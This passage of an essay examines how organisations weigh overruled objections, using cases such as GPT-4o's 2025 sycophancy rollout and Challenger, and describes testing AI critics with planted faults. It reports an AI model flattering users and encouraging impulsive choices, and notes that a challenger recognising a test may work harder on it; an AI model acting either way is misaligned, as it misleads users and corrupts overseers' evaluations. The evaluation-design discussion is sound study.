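On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered the testers' unease but released the update anyway because users had responded well. Within two days it saw the problem, and on April 28 it began to restore the earlier version.

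The users' approval was a poor answer to the testers' objections. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI counts the same kind of ratings in its trials with users. If people reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches because of testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. Applying that rule to every vague doubt would stop many sound releases. It would work better if an uneasy tester had a day to find examples. A colleague could check a claim like "It praised the user for stopping their medication in 6 of 10 conversations" in an hour.

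### What famous cases leave out

In four of these five cases the objectors were right in some important way, and in the fifth, Starliner, they may have been. These cases don't show that challengers are usually right, because people write books and hold inquiries about disasters, but hardly anyone records the many times a decider correctly overruled an objection.

Suppose deciders overrule 1,000 objections, 50 of which are right. Half of those 50 lead to failures serious enough for an inquiry, which gives 25 well-known cases. Of the 950 mistaken objections, only one in a hundred leaves any public trace, which adds about 10 more. Someone who collects the published cases will find that the challenger was right in 25 out of 35, or 71%, even though only 5% of all the overruled objections were right.

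In early 1966, Ball tried to stop Johnson from resuming the bombing of North Vietnam. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he wrote that sustained bombing "will more than likely lead us into war with Red China". Johnson resumed the bombing, but war with China did not follow. Ball may still have been right that the risk was too high, but a decider who had simply learned to trust him would have been misled about how likely that war was.

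A good outcome doesn't prove that overruling an objection was sound. In 1985 NASA formally restricted shuttle launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before the Challenger disaster. All six returned safely despite having the same design fault.

So these cases can show where an objection stalled, but not how often challengers are right or how often a decider should give way. Reinartz's failure to pass on the engineers' warning was a fault in the process, and would have been one even if the O-rings had held.

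### What separates heeded objections from ignored ones

The cases and the experiments suggest seven conditions that help an objection get a proper hearing. The support for them is uneven.

| Condition | Experiments | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives before people commit themselves | Yes, for preferences stated early in a discussion | Ball |
| It makes a specific claim that others can check | Indirect | GPT-4o |
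| It reaches someone above the proposer | None | Challenger |
| The challenger doesn't have to prove that the plan will fail | None, but a formal model is relevant | Ball, Challenger |
| The decider isn't already convinced | Yes | Israel in 2023 |
| The challenger has raised few false alarms | Very little | Israel in 1973 |
| The disagreement hasn't become personal | Studies of teams, mostly not experiments | Starliner |

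*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews experiments with hidden profile tasks. In one, just telling people what the others preferred made their decisions worse. In another, people often stuck to a wrong first choice even after hearing every fact they needed to correct it.

Asking groups to hold back their preferences is only a partial remedy. Klocke cites three studies that tried it. Groups discussed more facts in all three, but only two of the studies measured decision quality, and only one of those found an improvement. Klocke's own experiment trained groups to avoid these biases. The trained groups discussed more information and favoured their first preferences less, but their decisions were no better. Collecting objections before anyone names a favourite takes almost no effort, so an organisation should do it, though it may not improve decisions.

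A checkable claim gives the decider something to investigate. In the fact-checking experiment described in "Deciding whether an uncertainty score is enough", raters did better with quotations they could check than with an AI's verdict. But deciders can still reject a specific claim, as they did when Thiokol's engineers named an exact temperature.

Giving the challenger direct access to the decision-maker isn't enough either, since Ball spoke to the president in person. Access helps mainly by preventing a single manager between the two from ending the discussion.

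#### Who has to prove what

Suppose losing the vehicle would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying the launch. A delay is then worthwhile if it removes more than a 0.1% chance of disaster. If the challenger had to prove the launch unsafe, they would have to show a chance of disaster close to 100%, so a launch with a 30% chance of killing the crew would be allowed. Requiring proof that the launch is safe is also unworkable, because nobody can prove that a rocket has no risk. The decider should work out the threshold by comparing the harm of a delay with the harm of a disaster before hearing the objection.

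A default in the proposer's favour does have the advantage of discouraging weak objections. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) shows this with a model of a committee in which two members each have an idea. A good idea is worth v to everyone and a mediocre one is worth nothing. Whoever's idea wins also gets a private benefit b, such as a leading role in carrying it out.

Suppose 40% of ideas are good, v is 10 and b is 5. A member with a mediocre idea gets 5 if it wins but can expect only 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the other member's idea wins, so they push their own. Under majority voting both members do this, and the group wastes time on bad ideas. If one of them is the leader, the leader's idea becomes the default, and the other member speaks up only when confident of having something better.

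But the leader may listen too little. A leader with a mediocre idea gains v − b by switching to a good one, so the gain falls from 5 to 1 as b rises from 5 to 9. The more attached leaders are to their own ideas, the less time they will spend examining anyone else's. Dessein finds that leaders become dismissive when such conflicts of interest are large and the problem is complex. An independent moderator can then help by ensuring enough discussion.

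The model is about rival ideas, not safety warnings, and it assumes that nobody is afraid or confused. Still, it supports setting the burden of proof according to the stakes. For small, reversible decisions, the challenger should have to show that the plan is probably wrong. For decisions that could do severe or permanent harm, the proposer should have to show that the plan stays within tested limits, and someone else should chair the discussion.

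#### When the decider already believes the plan will work

People who check a belief can become more confident in it even when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. They saw an AI's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online.

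After this research, participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose on average, even on questions where the AI was wrong. It rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped somewhat. But participants ended up right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

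Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, but it didn't help. Experts later judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for wrong AI answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

A decider who says "we looked into it and found no problem" may have made the same mistake, although the participants weren't experts and a board may know its own business better than they knew surgery. To guard against this mistake, the decider can write down, before any checking starts, what finding would change the decision. If nobody looked where that finding could turn up, the lack of bad news is very weak evidence that there is no problem.

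#### False alarms and personal conflict

Repeated false alarms probably make people listen less, but the evidence is limited. In spring 1973 Israel took expensive precautions against an Egyptian attack that didn't come, and historians often give this as one reason for its slow response when Egypt did attack that October. But the study of 55 experts mentioned in "Building an AI challenger for a human group" found no sign that frequent disagreement with an AI made them listen less. A challenger shouldn't hold back a serious objection to protect its record, but it should say how confident it is.

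The case for keeping disagreement impersonal is stronger. In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart combined many studies of teams and found that teams with more personal conflict performed worse. Teams with more disagreement about the work also performed worse, but the link was weaker where that disagreement stayed separate from personal conflict. Most of the studies compared existing teams, so poor results may have caused some of the conflict. Putting objections in writing helps keep them impersonal, since it is easier to delete an accusation from a draft than to take it back in a meeting.

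### A procedure for answering objections

An organisation can turn these conditions into a short timetable, such as the one below for a two-week decision. A smaller decision could go through the same steps in a day. Nobody has tested the timetable as a whole.

| Working days before the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | The proposer submits the plan. The decider states who has to prove what, and which findings would change the decision. |
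| 5 | Deadline for objections. |
| 3 | The proposer answers each serious objection in writing. |
| 2 | The challenger marks each one as answered or unanswered, and may appeal. |
| 1 | The person who hears the appeal rules on it. |
| 0 | The decider decides, and a named person accepts any remaining risk. |

The deadline for objections should fall before anyone announces the plan, signs a contract or tells staff to prepare. It can't be absolute, because important facts can arrive late. The forecast that worried Thiokol's engineers came less than a day before the space shuttle Challenger launched. A late objection should count if it rests on a fact that nobody had at the deadline. If there is no time to answer it, the decider should delay if going ahead is likely to do more harm than waiting.

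A serious objection is one that would change the decision if it were true. The proposer has three acceptable replies: change the plan, run a test, or explain why the objection is wrong or the risk is worth taking. The explanation must address the fault the challenger described. William Bundy replied to Ball's memorandum with a substantial paper but left some of the arguments unanswered. Numbering the objections and answering each under its number makes such gaps obvious.

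A proposer can still write a reply that sounds reasonable but doesn't answer the objection, and a decider can pretend to listen after making up their mind. A written reply at least lets other people see this and check the reasoning later.

The person who accepts the risk should have authority over whoever would suffer the harm, and should sign a sentence that describes the harm in plain words. "I have considered all the concerns" is too vague. The managers with final authority over the Challenger launch didn't know that engineers had objected because of the O-rings. If those managers had been required to sign a statement of the O-ring risk, someone would have had to tell them.

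Every appeal should go to one named person senior to both the proposer and the decider (see "Separating the challenger from those who propose and decide" for the choice of reporting line). That person should rule only on whether the objection has received a real answer. If it hasn't, the proposer must answer it before the decision goes ahead. Otherwise, the matter is closed unless new evidence turns up. These limits keep a stubborn challenger from blocking a plan forever, and they mean the senior person doesn't have to become an expert in the subject.

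### A filled-in objection and answer

Suppose a company wants to release an update to its chatbot. A tester feels the new version is too agreeable and spends a day looking for examples before writing this objection.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the update to all users on Friday, March 20 |
| Objection 1 | The update endorses users' risky plans more often than the current version does. |
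| Evidence | In 40 test conversations, the update endorsed the plan in 16 and the current version in 9. The transcripts are in the test folder. |
| What would settle it | Run 400 conversations on each version. This would take one day and cost $2,000. |
| If it is true | Do not release the update to everyone. |
| Challenger's confidence | About 60%, because the sample is small |
| Proposer's answer | We ran the test. The update endorsed 31% of plans and the current version 24%, so the problem is real but smaller than it first looked. We will release the update to 1% of users while we work on a fix. We will release it to everyone only if the fixed version scores 24% or less on a new test. |
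| Challenger's reply | Answered. No appeal. |
| Risk accepted by | The head of product: "I accept that 1% of our users may get worse advice about risky plans until we fix this." |

The first test's result could easily have been a fluke. With only 40 conversations on each version, a gap as large as 16 to 9 would come up about one time in ten even if the versions were equally agreeable. The objection was still worth making, because it was specific enough for a simple test to settle.

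"Users liked the update in our trial" would not have been an acceptable answer. It may well be true, but it doesn't address the fault, because people often like a chatbot that endorses their plans.

A team of AI agents can use the same form, with a program that blocks the next step while any entry is blank. The program can't check whether a reply meets the objection, so the challenger should judge that and send any objection that hasn't been met to a person. Someone should also read a random sample of the replies that the challenger accepted, in case it has become too easy to satisfy.

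## Testing whether the challenger finds real faults

Answering objections carefully is worth the effort only if enough of them are right. An organisation can estimate this by giving the challenger some proposals with known faults and some known to be sound, and counting how often it objects to each kind.

### Three rates to measure

The hit rate is the share of flawed proposals in which the challenger finds the fault. Objecting to a flawed proposal for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a hit. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that draw a serious objection. The share of objections that are right depends on both rates and on how common flawed proposals are.

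Suppose an organisation makes 200 decisions, of which 20 are flawed. The challenger objects to 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger objects | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Challenger doesn't object | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 48 objections, 12 are right, so a good decider should overrule most of them. The objections are still informative because a proposal that draws one has a 25% chance of being flawed, compared with about 5% for a proposal that doesn't.

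| Version of the example | Right objections | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| The false-alarm rate halves to 10% | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| The hit rate rises to 90% | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| 100 of the 200 decisions are flawed | 60 | 20 | 75% |

When flawed proposals are rare, there are many more sound ones that can trigger false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore increases the share of alarms that identify real faults more than raising the hit rate to 90% does.

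The last row matters for testing because a test set usually contains far more faults than ordinary work. A challenger whose objections are right 75% of the time in a test could be right only 25% of the time in use. To estimate how often objections will be right in use, the organisation should combine the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the test with its own estimate of the proportion of real proposals that are flawed.

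### What false alarms cost

Suppose each answer takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. Answering all 48 objections takes 960 hours and costs $96,000, including 720 hours spent on false alarms. If the decider acts on nine of the 12 correct objections, and each flawed decision would have cost $10,000, the organisation avoids $90,000 in losses. It is therefore $6,000 worse off than it would have been without the challenger, before counting the challenger's salary.

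With half as many false alarms, the answers cost $60,000 and the organisation comes out $30,000 ahead. The challenger then breaks even if each flawed decision would lose about $6,700, down from about $10,700. If each flawed decision would lose $1 million, even the original 48 answers would be well worth their cost. The calculation should also include the value lost when a false alarm leads the decider to cancel a sound project.

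An organisation can save effort by checking the facts behind an objection before anyone writes a full answer. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes software that does this for peer reviews of scientific papers. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper had no summary of its takeaways, and the authors replied that every experiment section ended with one. About 4.8% of the comments in one set of reviews contained a factual error. In a simulation, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper found an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one. An objection can be factually correct and still not matter, so this check would remove only some false alarms.

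### Planting the faults

Faults that are easy to plant are often easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and found that AI systems caught the first set too easily for it to be a useful test. Litvak made the next sets harder by also deleting information, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by all the systems, and all seven were omissions. A test for a business challenger should likewise include some proposals that leave out a cost or a condition.

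For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and they were supposed to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than natural ones, so the researchers also tested critics on bugs that other reviewers had found earlier. An organisation can likewise test its challenger on faults already found in its own past decisions.

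The faults should vary in severity, because a single hit rate may not show that a challenger finds only obvious mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the subtlest numerical errors were small mismatches between a paper's abstract and its text, while the most blatant included percentages that added up to more than 100%. The strongest AI reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

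Somebody should also check the answer key. The 713 paper-and-error pairs in *FLAWS* (2025) came from language models, with no guarantee that every error was valid. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) audited the materials behind an earlier test of AI code reviewers and found that the published checking code for one set of problems had never run the lines that test whether a program's output is correct.

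Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of the challenger's hit rate. If a challenger finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate is about 36% to 81%. If it finds 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 70%. A small test can identify a very poor challenger but can't show which of two decent ones is better.

### Hiding the tests and grading the objections

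A challenger that recognises a test may work harder on it. Test proposals should therefore be mixed in with real ones and use the same format, and only someone outside the challenger's team should know which they are. The safest approach is to plant faults only in copies that never reach the decider. If the test uses old decisions, a human challenger may remember the outcome, and an AI model may have been trained on the documents. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the training problem by using papers that appeared after every model's knowledge cut-off. They also gave each reviewer a clean copy of every paper.

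Graders should not know who wrote an objection. McAleese and colleagues showed their graders four critiques of the same code side by side without naming the sources. Programmers who graded descriptions of bugs they had planted themselves typically gave higher ratings than independent graders did.

A team can test a challenger by grading its criticisms as scientists did in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and if it had at least some significance, whether the evidence for it was sufficient. Grading this way shows whether a challenger's criticisms are wrong, trivial or poorly supported. The questionnaire in *AI-Assisted Peer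 Review at Scale* (2026), from a trial at a large AI conference, also covers whether a review raised points the reader had not considered.

Graders must judge every serious objection, including those that match no planted fault. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted all unmatched findings as false alarms, even when they correctly identified a fault that was there before the test. This kind of scoring could penalize a challenger for finding real faults that the test's writers missed. If graders find a real fault in a supposedly sound proposal, they should move the proposal to the flawed group.

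### Comparing with the same effort on ordinary review

A fair test compares the challenger with ordinary reviewers who get the same time and tools, and instructions written with equal care. A challenger that finds 60% of planted faults isn't necessarily useful, because a colleague with the same documents and hours might find 70%.

Instructions alone can greatly change how many errors a reviewer catches. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the AI agent Claude Code with the same model and tools but two different prompts. It caught 28.8% of planted errors in astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions. An organisation that gives its challenger a long checklist and its ordinary reviewers a single sentence could easily mistake the effect of the checklist for the effect of the role.

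The same comparison can show whether a complicated system is worth its price. Zubeldia and colleagues also built SKEPTHICAL, a team of AI agents that use models from three companies, run calculations and read the cited papers. It caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. A single model, GPT-5.5, caught 68.9% with a concise version of the detailed instructions, and the difference could be due to chance.

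### CriticGPT and its successors

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code. Its results were an early sign that an AI could do this work better than paid reviewers. It caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced programmers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, graders preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The programmers were OpenAI's usual contractors, and some lacked knowledge of the particular software, so the best human reviewers might have done better.

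CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims, so a critic could catch more real bugs just by writing more. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. This is a good reason to have a person review an AI challenger's objections before they reach a busy decider.

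The researchers then tried a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human grader had called "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, people who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second grader gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out and the critiques may have swayed the graders.

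In 2026 researchers tested newer systems on whole scientific papers:

| Test | Planted errors | Best system | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) | Errors in eight subject areas | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 100 in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% |
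| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of model. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt caught 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so an organisation should run its own test before relying on these figures.

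Combining systems raises the hit rate. Six models together caught 83.3% of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues, and all of Litvak's systems together caught 93 out of 100. But their false alarms add up too, and Litvak didn't measure those. The best single system in that test made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, and nobody knows how many of its other comments were right. Pairing AI critics may also add less than pairing people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers on 3%, which fits the evidence on shared errors in "Building a challenger into a team of AI agents".

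### How often AI critics are wrong

Published false-alarm figures are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, where the rate is the share of objections to clean papers that were clearly false. SKEPTHICAL's rate on astrophysics papers was 2.8%, but it raised 106 objections to 15 clean papers, or about seven each. Some of those objections may have identified real faults, and many may have been too minor to affect a decision. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a challenger would object seriously to a sound plan. Reliability also varied by subject. Judges rejected only 3% of general objections as false, but they rejected 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning.

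*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) uses human reviewers' comments as the standard for judging AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews covered most of those comments but added 4 to 54 others per paper. Counting all the additional comments as false alarms is probably too harsh. Kim and colleagues found that about a quarter of AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. In their study, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. They also tended to inflate minor issues, which matches complaints from users of OpenAIReview, though those users still clicked "like" 1.44 times for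 every "dislike".

Code gives a cleaner measure, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often rejected correct programs, especially when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. Farrag corrected errors in the answer key and found a much smaller problem. Six models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix the code. For 100 programs of which 10 have bugs, asking for explanations and fixes would produce about nine working fixes and about five false alarms, two more than asking for a verdict alone. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if somebody tests each fix before using it, because some "fixes" to correct programs broke them.

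### Judging plans is harder than finding errors

All these tests plant errors that someone can check, such as a wrong sum or a misquoted source. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out questions such as whether a paper was important or its experiments were adequate. Boards spend much of their time on questions like these. A challenger that finds every arithmetic error in an expansion plan may still be unable to judge whether the company should expand.

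*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgment using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to choose the proposal in each pair that the experts preferred.

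The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most models did no better than chance (50%). With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

According to Baig and colleagues, swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An organisation that asks an AI to compare plans should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and ignore the verdict if it changes. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

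Human judgment was unreliable too. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they felt strongly confident about. The 77% comes from keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores, so it overstates how well experts agree on ordinary proposals. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the AI had written little reasoning and had not searched the web. Longer study might improve both scores.

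AI does better when it can test its ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models chose experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and tasks differed from those in *TASTE*, so feedback may not be the only reason for the better result.

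*TASTE* tests how well a model chooses between plans. A model that chooses badly might still raise good objections to both plans, so an organisation should test the two abilities separately. It can plant faults to test whether the challenger finds checkable errors. To test judgments about plans, it should first have several experts independently compare pairs of old proposals, then keep only the pairs on which they agree. If they rarely agree, the test has no usable answer key. Until an AI challenger passes this test of judgment, it should point out faults and missing facts without recommending whether to approve the plan. "Using overruled objections to judge an institution" covers another check, which uses real outcomes.

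### Signs of a failing challenger

An organisation can look for four warning signs between tests. The first is generic objections, such as "the timeline may be optimistic". Someone can check for these by seeing whether the objection would also fit a different proposal. The remedy is to require each objection to include a quotation or figure from the proposal and a check against the original evidence. Access to that evidence may not be enough. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Claude Code could download the papers that an article cited, but it never did. SKEPTHICAL was required to read them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

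A challenger may also raise the same objection every time. If the objection is usually right, the organisation should fix the cause, for example by adding a missing cost line to its proposal template. If it is usually wrong, the decider should tell the challenger to drop it unless there is new evidence. If the challenger still can't find any other objections, it needs different instructions or a different underlying model, or it should be replaced.

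Silence is harder to interpret, because the proposals may simply be good. The challenger in the 200-decision example objects to 24% of proposals, so it would stay silent through ten in a row about 6% of the time, and through twenty in a row less than 1% of the time. The organisation can test a silent challenger with planted faults. If the challenger still finds its usual share of them, its silence suggests that the real proposals are good. If it misses them, the organisation should check whether the challenger has lost access to documents, has too little time or has started to fear the proposer.

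Finally, the proposer could have written some of the objections themselves. The organisation can easily measure this by asking the proposer to list the plan's weaknesses before the challenger starts. If almost every objection is already on that list, the challenger is adding very little. It may be relying on the proposer's summary, in which case it needs the original files and conversations with staff who doubt the plan. If it already has those, the organisation should check whether the proposer controls the challenger's pay or instructions and, if so, appoint someone more independent.

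## Using overruled objections to judge an institution

An organisation can have an excellent challenger and still decide badly, because the decider may accept mistaken objections and overrule correct ones. To detect this, someone has to review real decisions and see what happened after the decider overruled an objection. An objection counts as overruled if the decider considered it, answered it and left the decision unchanged.

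### What to record

The organisation should write the entry before it acts on the decision, because people who know how a project ended tend to remember an early objection as wiser or sillier than it was. Here is a possible entry for the payroll contract in "Building an AI challenger for a human group":

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | The supplier has missed two of its last five deadlines. |
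| Predicted failure | At least one payroll run will be late in the first 12 months. |
| Challenger's estimate | 40% |
| Answer | Both missed deadlines were for installing software. The supplier has never paid a client's staff late. |
| Result | Overruled, with no change to the contract |
| Overruled by | The committee, by five votes to one |
| Check | The internal auditor will look at the payment dates 12 months after the contract starts. |

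The failure that an objection predicts matters most. A prediction that a payroll run will be late can be checked against the payment dates, but nobody could prove that "the supplier is unreliable" is wrong. If the contract goes badly for an unrelated reason, such as a data leak, the decision was still flawed, but the challenger shouldn't get credit for predicting the failure.

Decisions that nobody challenged also need a check date, since they are the natural comparison. Someone other than the proposer or the decider should do the checking.

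Some institutions already require decision-makers to answer overruled objections in writing. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) cites a 2013 comparison of dissent systems that included the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

The record should list ignored objections separately. An objection counts as ignored if it received no reasoned answer before the decision, even if someone answered it afterwards. If 10 of 36 rejected objections were ignored, the organisation has a problem with its procedure that it can fix at once, without waiting years for outcomes. Only the other 26 are evidence about the decider's judgment.

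### Why the overruling rate says little

In the 200-decision example in "Testing whether the challenger finds real faults", the challenger objected to 48 proposals and was right about 12. It missed eight flawed proposals among the other 152.

Suppose two institutions, Alder and Birch, each face these 200 decisions. Each accepts 12 objections, cancels those projects, and overrules the other 36. Alder's deciders weigh the objections well, while Birch's do no better than picking at random.

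| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Objections overruled | 36 of 48 (75%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Overruled objections that were right | 3 of 36 (8.3%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Accepted objections that were right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Flaws among unchallenged decisions | 8 of 152 (5.3%) | 8 of 152 (5.3%) |
| Flawed projects that went ahead | 11 | 17 |
| Sound projects cancelled | 3 | 9 |

Both institutions overrule 75% of objections, but Birch lets six more flawed projects through and cancels six more sound ones than the other does. An institution that overrules 75% of 48 objections, 12 of which are right, could have rejected all 12 of the right ones or none of them.

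It is more useful to compare decisions made over an objection with unchallenged ones. At Alder, a challenged proposal has a 25% chance of being flawed. That chance falls to 8.3% once the deciders have examined the objection and overruled it, which is close to the 5.3% for proposals that drew no objection. At Birch it stays at 25%, so the deciders' review has not helped separate flawed proposals from sound ones.

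These numbers are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 22% for Alder's rate and 12% to 42% for Birch's. The interval for unchallenged decisions is 2% to 10%. If Alder and Birch were equally good, a gap as large as three against nine would turn up by chance about one time in nine. Each would need roughly 80 overruled objections, more than twice as many as it has, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

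The comparison with unchallenged decisions is more conclusive for Birch. If overruled decisions were no riskier than unchallenged ones, a rate as high as 9 in 36 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. So Birch's managers have good reason to think they are overruling objections they should accept. Alder's managers can't be sure they are doing well, because their true rate could be several times the rate for unchallenged decisions.

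The organisation could tell the two apart much sooner by looking at the accepted objections. At Alder, 75% of these were right, compared with 8.3% of the overruled ones, and a gap that wide would almost never happen by chance. But a cancelled project has no outcome, so the organisation can check whether the objection was right only if it runs a test before cancelling.

Accepted objections also matter because a timid institution would look perfect if we counted only wrongly overruled objections. If it accepts all 48 objections, it wrongly overrules none, but it cancels 36 sound projects.

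### Company hotlines

The largest body of evidence on internal complaints comes from whistleblowing hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2018) analysed more than 1.2 million internal reports from employees of American public companies. They measured how actively each company used its system by how many reports employees filed, how much information the reports contained and how often managers looked at them.

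Companies with more active hotlines later had fewer legal problems. For each standard deviation of extra use, they faced 3.9% fewer serious lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) extended the work to nearly two million reports from over 1,000 companies and found that companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines.

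A high number of reports therefore predicted the opposite of what many managers expect. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling its staff that the hotline exists.

The results don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with active hotlines were also older and more profitable, and companies that showed signs of misstating their earnings used their hotlines less. Good management may explain both the busy hotlines and the fewer lawsuits. NAVEX Global, which supplied the data, also sells hotlines.

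Secondhand reports were more informative than firsthand ones. Welch (2020), in *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, writes that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. More secondhand reports from employees were also associated with fewer lawsuits and lower settlements the next year, but firsthand reports had no such link. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing*, explain that firsthand reports are more often minor complaints, such as a broken thermostat, while secondhand ones more often concern something like a colleague's suspected embezzlement.

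Most of these reports allege a problem that already exists, whereas a challenger objects to a proposal. The research also didn't track individual complaints that managers rejected. It supports treating a rise in objections as a possible good sign, but it can't show whether a company overrules the right objections.

### Hospital teams that report more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across the units. Staff in units with more detected errors tended to rate their nurse manager and their team more highly, with correlations of about 0.74.

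Edmondson's explanation is that the figures reflected both how many mistakes people made and how willing they were to mention them. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the figures, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

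Errors known only because someone volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the nurse manager coached the staff, while for errors that also appeared in the charts the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. An institution that wants to know its real error rate therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report errors.

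The error counts show how badly a ranking by reported problems could mislead a hospital board, which might praise the unit where nurses were most afraid to report errors. The study didn't show that open units were safer. Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, and the error counts didn't predict any later outcome.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

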